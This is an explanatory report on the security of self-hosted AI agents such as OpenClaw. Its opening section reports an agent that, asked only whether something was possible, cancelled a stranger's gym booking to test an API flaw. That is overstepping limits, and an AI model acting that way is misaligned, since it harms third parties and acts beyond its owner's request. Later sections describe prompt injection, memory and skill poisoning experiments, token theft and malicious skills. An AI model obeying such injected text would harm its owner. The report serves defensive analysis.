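The agent first found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC's account of the reply. The agent reported that the gym's API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and "it actually went through", which moved Bird from fourth to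 third.

Bird asked the agent to undo the change. It replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) adds that the agent reportedly acknowledged it should have used a dry run. Bird then had it write to the booking-software company about the flaw.

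Bird had asked the agent whether something was possible, and it answered by trying it on a real person, although he had not asked it to cancel anyone's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, used the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. ASD published the notice the day after the ABC's report (ASD, 2026).

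The gym's software also gave the agent a permission that Bird didn't know about. Members should be able to cancel only their own reservations, but the server let them cancel other people's too. Even an owner who had thought carefully about what a gym login allows would have been wrong about it. An agent can do whatever both its harness and the outside service allow, and neither stopped this one from cancelling someone else's reservation.

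The public evidence comes mainly from Bird. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists two reports, the ABC's and Bird's own blog post, and the gym has not publicly confirmed the story. Many readers doubted it because Bird works in the AI business. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but he did not say that it had. He later deleted the post and declined a BBC interview. The booking-software company would not discuss specific security matters with the ABC, and Anthropic did not respond to the broadcaster.

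The accounts also differ on how far ahead the agent could book. The ABC passage that Schneier quotes gives several weeks, while Bird and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both give months.

A later experiment makes the story more believable. The security firm Aikido built an imitation gym-booking service with the two reported flaws and connected it to an April version of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. In ten conversations, the agent got around the booking limit nine times, five of them after the user's first message. It cancelled another user's reservation twice. The researchers never told it to exploit a flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

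Ten conversations are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere. Aikido also ran the model without extended reasoning, and the researchers thought turning it on would probably have led to more refusals. Still, no attacker was involved and nobody told the agent to break in. Under the same conditions, the model cancelled a stranger's booking in some runs but not in others.

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that this could happen with any harness, and that leading companies' latest models would usually reject such behaviour. He may be right about newer models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it had warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking. But an owner who relies on the model to refuse has no protection when it doesn't.

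### The gym request under four designs

If Bird had sent the same messages to an agent with read-only access to the gym's system, the agent could have checked the timetable and the waiting list but could not have removed anyone. The gym used GraphQL, an API request format in which "queries" read data and "mutations" change it, so a filter between the agent and the gym could have allowed queries and blocked mutations. OpenClaw's own read-only sessions restrict file editing and commands on the computer, so an owner would have to check separately what the agent could still change through a website.

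Read-only access would have prevented the harm but removed most of the agent's usefulness, because Bird wanted it to book classes for him and it could only have told him when to book. Read-only access would have suited Yue much better, since an agent can suggest emails to delete without having permission to delete them.

A list of allowed actions would have kept the booking. It might let the agent view the timetable, book a class for Bird, and cancel one of Bird's bookings. In Aikido's imitation service, one function handled every cancellation, so a list that simply allowed "cancel reservation" would have let the agent cancel a stranger's place. The tool has to check that the reservation is Bird's before it sends the request, a check that the gym's server lacked.

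OpenClaw's approved list can do this if somebody writes a suitable booking script. The owner can permit Python to run that one script and nothing else. The agent can write its own cancellation request if the owner permits Python in general, or if it can edit the approved script. With both gaps closed, this design would have prevented the cancellation while still booking Bird's classes. But someone has to write the script and fix it when the gym changes its website, and the agent can do only what the script's author foresaw. Bird argued that desktop agents usually need fairly generous permissions to be valuable, and he still thought the trade-off was worth it after the incident.

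Requiring approval before any change would have paused the agent just before the cancellation, but Bird might still have approved it if the prompt was unclear. "Cancel the reservation of the person in first place?" would have been easy to refuse. If he had instead seen a raw web request containing the word "cancelReservation" and a long identification number, he could have mistaken it for a step in changing his own booking. The approval prompt therefore needs to name the person or thing affected.

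This design also delays bookings, and a popular class may fill before the owner approves the request on their phone. Bird could have approved bookings in advance and kept the prompt for cancellations, which would have combined a list of allowed actions with an approval step.

An automatic reviewer might also have helped. Claude Code's classifier is meant to stop Claude from deleting anything it didn't create in the session unless the user has named it. A stranger's reservation seems to fit that description, but nobody has published a test of the classifier on such a case.

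A dry run would have reported the planned cancellation without sending it, but would have prevented the harm only if the harness enforced the dry run. If the model had to choose a dry run, Bird would have been relying on the same judgement that led it to test the flaw on a real person. Claude Code's plan mode can also depend on the model's judgement, because an agent that may run commands to explore could regard a live test as exploration.

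The agent was also trying to find out whether the server would accept an unauthorised cancellation, and a dry run could not have shown this because the request would never have left the computer. A safer test would have used a second account belonging to Bird, with the gym's permission. For an ordinary booking, a dry run would have added a delay without guaranteeing that the place would still be free when the real request went through.

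The gym's software company could have prevented the cancellation under any of these designs by checking who owned each reservation. TechRepublic notes that the security organisation OWASP ranked missing checks of this kind first among API risks in 2023. Amateur owners can't add these checks, and they generally can't tell which services lack them. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review the agents' actions, especially when other users may be affected. Booking a gym class would have looked low-risk to most people, so only the advice about review would likely have helped Bird.

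## Hostile text in what the agent reads and remembers

Nobody attacked Yue's agent or Bird's, but an agent that reads email and web pages takes in text from strangers, some of whom may want to misuse the agent. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an owner might ask for a summary of the day's email when one message tells AI assistants to forward the owner's bank statements to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the harness sends the statements.

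An attacker doesn't need permission to message the agent, because the agent reads the hostile text while carrying out its owner's request. A list of approved accounts can keep non-owners from messaging an agent directly, but it doesn't block hostile text on a web page the agent opens. Most of Shapira and colleagues' cases involved direct messages, but they also tried injection through outside files and the agents' memory.

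### Why prompt injection persists

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison explaining that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", so the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The harness can label a passage as the contents of a web page, but the label is also part of that sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow the label but does not guarantee it.

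Web developers had a similar problem when a visitor could type a database command into a search box and the site would run it. They fixed it by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This fix doesn't work for language models, because they have no separate channel for text that they should not treat as instructions.

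Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction doesn't work well either. "Please send me the March invoice" is an instruction, and the owner of an email assistant may want the agent to act on it. The same sentence from a fraudster is an attack, and the model often can't tell from the text whether the sender is entitled to the invoice.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. An owner therefore has to consider how often attacks will succeed and how much damage the agent could do when one does.

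### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal an owner's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email assistant usually has all three. The mailbox holds contracts and password-reset links, anyone can send mail to it, and the agent can send replies. Removing one feature at a time shows how much protection each removal gives and what the owner gives up.

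If the agent has no access to private data, an attacker can't use it to steal any. The owner could, for example, give the agent a new mailbox that receives only newsletters. A hostile newsletter might still get the agent to send spam in the owner's name, but the mailbox would have no bank statements to steal. However, the agent would be useless for the owner's real correspondence, and the mailbox would slowly fill with private data if people began writing to it.

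Removing untrusted content is difficult. The owner could let the agent read only messages from approved contacts, which would exclude most strangers. But a contact may forward a stranger's message, attach a document that someone else wrote, or lose control of their account. The agent would also miss any email from a new client.

Removing the agent's ability to send data out would probably inconvenience this owner the least, because the agent could still read everything, write summaries and prepare drafts for the owner to send. The owner would have to block every route out, not just email, since a web request can carry stolen data in its address and a shell command can upload a file. A hostile email could still put a false statement or a dangerous link into the summary, where the owner might trust it.

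Willison's test covers only theft. An agent can delete an inbox without an outward channel, so an owner worried about destruction has to restrict deletion as well. The test also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and an agent with all three features may run for months without encountering a hostile message.

### How memory prolongs an attack

If a hostile page or email gets the agent to save a false note in its long-term memory, the note remains after the session ends, even if the owner closes the page or deletes the email. Even if the harness labelled the text as web content when it arrived, the note appears without that label in the next session's system prompt, beside the owner's own instructions.

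Shared memory can undo an owner's effort to keep the three features apart. Suppose one session browses the web without access to email, while another handles email and never opens a web page. The web session has no private data to leak. But if both sessions share a memory file, a web page can plant a note that takes effect when the agent next handles email. To prevent this, the owner would have to give the sessions separate memories or stop the web session from writing to the shared one.

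A planted note may also take effect during a scheduled wake-up. By then, the owner may have no reason to connect the agent's behaviour with a page it read a week earlier.

### The "Your Agent, Their Asset" experiment

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what happens after an attacker has altered an agent's persistent state. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, but they controlled all the accounts and recipients and kept Stripe in test mode. They repeated the experiment with four models.

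The team wrote 12 attack scenarios. Six involved leaking private information, such as API keys, a passport scan or notes from a psychiatric evaluation. The other six involved actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers, ending a contract by email or permanently deleting recent messages.

Most attacks took place over two sessions. In the first, the researchers either got the agent to save false information or installed a harmful skill. In the second, they sent an ordinary-looking request that triggered the harmful action. For example, they had the agent record that its owner regularly issued batches of refunds. When they later asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking. An agent without the false record treated a batch refund as a significant financial step and asked for confirmation.

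The researchers divided persistent state into knowledge (what the agent has learned, mainly in MEMORY.md), identity (instruction files such as SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md) and capability (skills). They poisoned one kind at a time. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action without asking first, so even a request for missing information counted as a defence. They tested each model on 88 cases and ran the full set five times.

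| State of the files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge poisoned | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity poisoned | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability poisoned | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Even with clean files, the agents carried out about a quarter of the harmful requests without asking. Poisoning any one kind of state raised that average to between 64% and 74%.

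The four models took the harmful action in 90.8% of cases on average when a false note was already in MEMORY.md, compared with 70% when the researchers planted the false context earlier in the same conversation. The gap was widest for Opus 4.6, at 80% against 40%, while GPT-5.4 did almost equally badly in both cases. The models rarely refused to save the notes. Even Opus 4.6, the most resistant, saved 75% of them.

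Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and does not depend on the model. Their evidence is strongest for skills that contain scripts, which the harness can run without the model reading the code. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's text only 3.3% of the time but ran every harmful script. The conclusion is less convincing for the instruction files, because the choice of model made a large difference there. Attacks through these files succeeded 85.4% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 33.1% with Opus 4.6, though no model was safe.

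The experiment's percentages describe the harm that follows a successful intrusion, not how often a hostile email or web page would succeed in altering an agent's files. The researchers planted the false information through Telegram messages, so they already had the access that an outside attacker would first need to gain. The team also designed the scenarios by hand for a single harness, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

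### What the defences achieved and what they cost

The team tested its three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which attacks succeeded most often. The first added facts to the agent's memory, such as the fact that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to AGENTS.md, such as a requirement to confirm before acting on outside systems. The third was GuardianClaw, a skill with a checklist that the model goes through before any consequential action. The checklist covers whether the owner clearly asked for the action, whether it can be undone, how many items it affects, whether soft wording such as "routine" hides its impact, and whether the instruction makes sense coming from its source.

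| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |
| Checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |

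The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they only installed it, the model did not load it on its own, even before the sensitive operations listed in the checklist's description. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it is active therefore gets little protection from it. No defence did much against harmful scripts, because a checklist cannot stop code that the model doesn't inspect.

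To protect the memory and instruction files, the researchers also added a rule to AGENTS.md telling the agent to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate changes, such as saving a contact's details, that got through fell from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and the agent's ability to learn.

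The rule may block fewer useful changes than those figures suggest, because it told the agent to propose a change and wait, while the test counted whether the file had changed. An owner who answered the proposals could presumably have kept the useful ones, but would have had to approve nearly everything the agent saved. The owner would also have to recognise a bad entry, and a false backup address can look much like a real one. Because the protection was only a rule in the prompt, Sonnet 4.5 still saved 16.8% of the malicious changes. Making the files read-only in the operating system would enforce the restriction, provided the agent could not change that setting, but the agent would then need the owner's help to save anything to them.

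### Repeated exposure

A low success rate for each message can still produce a high risk over time. If each hostile message has a probability *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* messages is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th message. Only hostile messages count toward *n*, so an ordinary inbox might take years to receive that many, while an agent that browses the web all day could encounter that many sooner.

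Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists a message once will probably resist an identical copy, so a hundred copies add less risk than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single "very strong" attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

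Opus 4.6's results departed further from the formula in a test where it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach that level.

Dependence between attacks can also increase the risk. An attacker who sees what failed can write a better message, so the success rate may rise with each attempt. One success may leave a false note in the agent's memory that makes later attacks easier. Because many owners use the same few models, a message that works on one agent may well work on thousands of others.

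### Protection in the model and protection in the lab's products

An amateur using the API gets whatever resistance to prompt injection the provider has trained into the model. A lab's own product can have further checks around the model, and the amateur does not automatically get those.

Late in 2025, Anthropic published figures for its browser extension that separate the model's own resistance to attacks from the effect of added safeguards. An automated, adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 12.0% to 2.4% with the improved safeguards. An amateur who then connected the same model to a browser without similar checks would have lacked most of the protection that the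 extension's users had.

The models have since become more resistant to injection. In Gray Swan's general injection test, which allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's own software, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

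Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Cherny as saying that the success rate of prompt injection drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with two other defenses, prompt injection probes and Claude Code's auto mode. A probe is usually a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, which only the company running the model can do.

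| Protection | Where it operates | Does an OpenClaw owner get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to resist injection | The model | Yes, with the same model |
| Injection probes | The provider's systems | Only if the provider applies them to API traffic |
| Auto mode's classifier | Claude Code | No; OpenClaw has its own reviewer, which the owner has to choose |
| Browser safeguards | Anthropic's browser extension | No |

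Auto mode is the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison noted, so those customers get its checks even if they don't know about prompt injection. An OpenClaw owner has to know about the problem before looking for the equivalent setting.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports later results that are also relevant to amateurs because Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but the card also says it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A newer model, Fable 5.2, followed in November, and its card again includes a section on injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

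A better-trained model makes an amateur's agent harder to attack without any effort by the owner. Willison's warning in a 2025 post that once people combine tools themselves, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you", which the blogger jsr6720 quotes in *AI, LLM and attack vectors*, therefore now looks too strong. But the owner has to use the better-trained model for every task that involves untrusted text. Someone who saves money by using a cheaper model for web browsing or scheduled wake-ups may get much weaker protection on the tasks that bring in strangers' text.

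A provider's test results also may not carry over to a different harness. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. In the OpenClaw experiment, the same model took the harmful action in 44.2% of cases after researchers poisoned its knowledge. The tests measured different things, and the OpenClaw attackers started with far more access, but an owner who saw only the coding result could easily conclude that the model was immune to injection.

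## Exposed servers, software flaws and malicious add-ons

Attackers can compromise an agent through the software around its model, even if the model resists every prompt injection. The OpenClaw gateway, for example, accepts commands from anyone with the right password or token, so an attacker who gets one can use the agent's tools without tricking the model. An attacker can also exploit a programming error in the gateway, or publish malware as a skill and wait for owners to install it.

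### How a private gateway becomes public

Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that by default the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The owner manages the agent through a control page in a browser on that computer. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the gateway listens on every network connection by default, but Censys attributes public installations to owners who departed from the recommended setup.

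In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, explains how this happens. Cruz most often saw OpenClaw on rented cloud servers, a setup that many online influencers recommended. During setup, an owner who wants to reach the agent from anywhere can set the gateway to listen on all of the machine's network connections. On a home computer, the router would usually still block strangers, but a cloud server usually has a public address, so anyone on the internet can then try to open the control page.

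The control page then rejects the owner's unencrypted connection from outside, because the browser cannot confirm the device's identity. The error message recommends safer ways to connect but also names a setting that turns the check off. With the check off, only a password or token protects the gateway, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

Other owners get around the error with a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every request it forwards appears to come from that machine. The gateway trusts local connections, so it may treat a stranger as the owner. Cruz warns that this can leave an installation completely open, without a password.

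A proxy can require a password or pass the visitor's identity to the gateway, but the owner has to set this up, and the gateway has to check the identity information correctly. Corgea, a software security company, lists a later OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-53832, that involved forged identity information in setups with a trusted proxy on the same machine.

### How many installations were exposed

Published counts of exposed servers range from hundreds to half a million. The smallest comes from a researcher whose findings were included in an investigation of OpenClaw by MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* gives a count of more than 1,800, but in an AI-generated summary that does not identify who ran the scan.

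The larger counts come from scans by Bitsight, Censys and the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard. In late March, the blog CyberDesserts (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026) and an executive at the security company Cato Networks each searched Censys's data and got very different results.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Scanning body | What it counted |
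|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds | A security researcher | Control pages on the public internet |
| 1–27 January | Almost 1,000 | Bitsight | Distinct installations in its general scans |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 27 January–8 February | More than 30,000 | Bitsight | Distinct installations in daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port |
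| About 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| By 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Installations in its continuing scan |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Censys, searched by Cato Networks | Installations facing the internet |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | Installations that answered a scan on one of four ports |

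Some of the early growth was real. Bitsight detected 177% more installations on 28 January than on the day before, just after Google searches for the software peaked. But Bitsight and Censys also used different methods. Bitsight's total of 30,000 includes installations that had gone offline during the 13 days, while Censys's figure is for a single date. Censys also searched only for the project's first two names, so it may have missed installations that already displayed the name OpenClaw.

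SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 installations in the first 24 hours of scanning and a rising total after that. The company's public dashboard updated every 15 minutes, so journalists who looked at different times reported different numbers. Constantinescu noted that the total had passed 135,000 on the same day as much lower reports. The scan was probably still finding existing installations. Constantinescu took the difference as a sign of rapid growth, but that would have required owners to put almost 100,000 new installations online within about a day.

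The two March searches used the same company's data within days of each other, but their results differ by a factor of about eight. According to Claw Times's summary of a VentureBeat interview, the Cato executive looked up the larger number during the conversation. CyberDesserts published its search terms and restricted the results to recently scanned machines, so its figure is easier to check. CyberDesserts also concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% since February, but it compared scans by two different companies, so the true change could be quite different.

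A stranger can reach an exposed installation but may not be able to get in. Censys found that most of the exposed installations it saw required a token. A smaller number ran versions with known flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take over 12,812 of the 40,214 exposed installations, or about 32%, by running their own code on them.

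None of these counts shows how many installations attackers broke into. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity, but an address can appear in breach records for reasons unrelated to OpenClaw. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says researchers confirmed active exploitation and system takeovers in several countries, but the scans alone don't support that.

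Attackers were looking for exposed gateways, though. Cruz quotes a team whose decoy gateway received its first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the model and tried to send commands directly to the gateway.

### The one-click flaw

OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 have a flaw listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as high, at 8.8 out of 10.

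The fault was in the control page. A link to the page could include a gateway address, and the page would connect to that address without asking and send it the owner's stored token. If an owner who had logged in to the control page clicked a link containing the address of an attacker's server, the attacker received the token.

The attacker could then use the token to control the owner's real gateway. According to GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reproduces the project's own advisory, keeping the gateway private did not prevent this, because the owner's browser was on the same machine and could pass on the attacker's commands. According to MITRE, the attacker then turned off confirmation requests, moved the agent's commands out of the sandbox and ran commands directly on the computer. The attack took milliseconds after the click.

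The security company depthfirst announced the discovery of the flaw on 1 February in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). OpenClaw had released the fix shortly before, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA recorded a working demonstration of the attack but no active use by criminals.

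### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is OpenClaw's main marketplace for skills. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, or just under 8%.

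Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. A typical skill was presented as a tool for summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet, but its instructions told the owner to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not scan. On a Mac, the owner had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and cryptocurrency wallets. An owner who followed these instructions infected the computer before the agent had used the skill.

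A few skills hid the attack in code that otherwise worked. One searched a prediction market, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another was presented as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

Other researchers got different totals. "Towards Secure Agent Skills" reports that the Chinese security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. That is more than Koi had found eleven days later, so the two probably counted differently. Repeated uploads may partly explain the gap. *Technical Report* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub, but it counted renamed copies separately and left many suspicious skills unreviewed. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it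 analysed in the first few weeks were malicious.

A larger study, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), examined 66,157 ClawHub skills from a snapshot taken on 20 April. Automatic analysis flagged 2,473 for closer inspection, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious through tests and manual review of the evidence. That is just under 1% of the marketplace, compared with Koi's 12%. The share fell partly because ClawHub had grown to 23 times its earlier size, and the methods also differed. The number of malicious skills was still higher than in Koi's first audit.

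These studies counted the skills on offer, not how many people installed them. Download numbers are a poor substitute because attackers can inflate them. In a demonstration that MITRE investigated, researchers exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's API to make a harmful skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

### How separate weaknesses combine

MITRE's investigation covers four cases reported between 25 January and 3 February: exposed control pages, the poisoned skill, the one-click flaw and a hostile web page. Researchers, not criminals, carried out the attacks. In each case, a weakness that might otherwise have caused only limited damage gave the attacker access to another part of the agent.

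Through the exposed control pages, the researcher read the gateway's configuration file, which held credentials for the owner's connected services. The researcher then used the agent's chat window to make it run skills, and gained full administrator rights inside its container. Leaving a login page open to the internet is a common server mistake, but here it also gave a stranger access to the owner's other accounts and control of the agent.

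In the web-page case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer did have to fool the model. Their page used prompt injection to get the model to run a script that added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The researchers could then send the agent new orders from their own server. A better-trained model might have stopped the attack at the start, but the harness also let a script change the agent's standing instructions.

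An owner can often break such a chain at one point, though not always the one they expect. A strong password would have kept the researcher out of the exposed control pages. A sandbox would not have stopped the one-click attack, because the stolen token let the attacker turn the sandbox off. Before version 2026.4.20, the agent itself could also change the sandbox rules and the gateway's authentication, because OpenClaw's limit on the settings an agent can change did not protect them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026). A model that followed a hostile instruction could have weakened both permanently.

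MITRE rated most of the techniques "demonstrated", meaning someone had shown they worked. It gave the stronger rating "realized" to only a few, including harmful skills and the theft of data through an agent's tools.

An agent can also be at risk from a service it has joined. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had an exposed database. Even an owner who had secured the gateway perfectly had no control over how Moltbook stored the agent's data. Anyone who obtains an agent's key to such a site can post under its name, and other agents may read the posts. Fortune (2026) quoted George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, who put the number of agents on Moltbook at 770,000 in early February. Chalhoub called much of their conversation "performative" but considered the site a live demonstration of the dangers that security researchers had warned about.

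### Patches, screening and the Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, according to Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Steinberger complained that many of the others described intended behaviour, such as the agent running commands.

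OpenClaw's maintainers assume that each agent has one trusted user. They may therefore not count a report of strangers misusing a shared agent as a flaw in the software, even when it describes a real danger to a careless owner.

The published reports led to many repairs. Steinberger lists fixes for faulty authentication, sandbox escapes and mistakes in the approval system. The maintainers also moved functions out of the core program, which left less code for attackers to target, and changed how OpenClaw handles passwords and keys to keep them out of prompts and logs. Serious flaws continued to appear. On 23 April, OpenClaw patched four flaws that attackers could combine to steal data and gain lasting control, one with a severity score of 9.6, according to ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*.

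ClawHub began screening skills with its own moderation software and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. *MalSkills* (2026), a study from March, still found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across three marketplaces that already had security checks, including ClawHub. Screening is difficult because a harmful skill may contain no suspicious code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) argues that reviewers also have to consider what a skill is meant to do and where it sends data.

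Stricter screening also blocks honest authors. Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious.

The marketplace removed most of the malicious skills that researchers identified. When "From Instructions to Exploits" checked its 627 skills again on 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable, and ClawHub had labelled all of them malicious or suspicious. But new ones kept appearing, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported another batch on 25 June, including two that stole information from Macs.

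In September, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, a security company. OpenAI, where Steinberger works, arranged it through a programme for open-source software called Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits used AI to search for flaws, and its engineers manually reviewed every finding before sending it to the maintainers, according to OpenAI. The engineers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all the actionable vulnerabilities in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

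Several of the flaws concerned permissions that changed or were lost during a long task. For example, an agent might continue a job after its owner had withdrawn the access it was using. In other cases, the software checked one file or action and then used another. These are familiar programming errors, but they matter more in a program that works unattended for hours. The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging, especially after the flaws of January and April, but it cannot show how many flaws the auditors missed.

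One of the professionally built agents that Eykholt and colleagues attacked also had a faulty permission check. The check was meant to limit the agent to an approved list of commands, but two ordinary text and file utilities on the list could start other programs, including ones that were not approved.

### Owners who do not update or who change the defaults

An OpenClaw fix protects only the owners who install it, whereas a company that hosts an agent can fix it for all its customers at once. Claw Times notes that OpenClaw has no central way to update every installation or shut them all down. Constantinescu reported in February that thousands of exposed installations remained unpatched although fixes were available.

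Some people set up new agents with outdated versions of the software. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations rise after the project had been renamed OpenClaw. The Moltbot versions let an owner run the gateway without a password or token, an option that the first release under the new name removed.

Updates also can't correct every choice an owner makes. Even a patched gateway may still give strangers the owner's access if it sits behind a badly configured proxy, and it is still easy to enter if its token is easy to guess. The maintainers can make such mistakes harder, as they did by requiring a password or token, but some owners will look for a way around any check that stops their agent from working.

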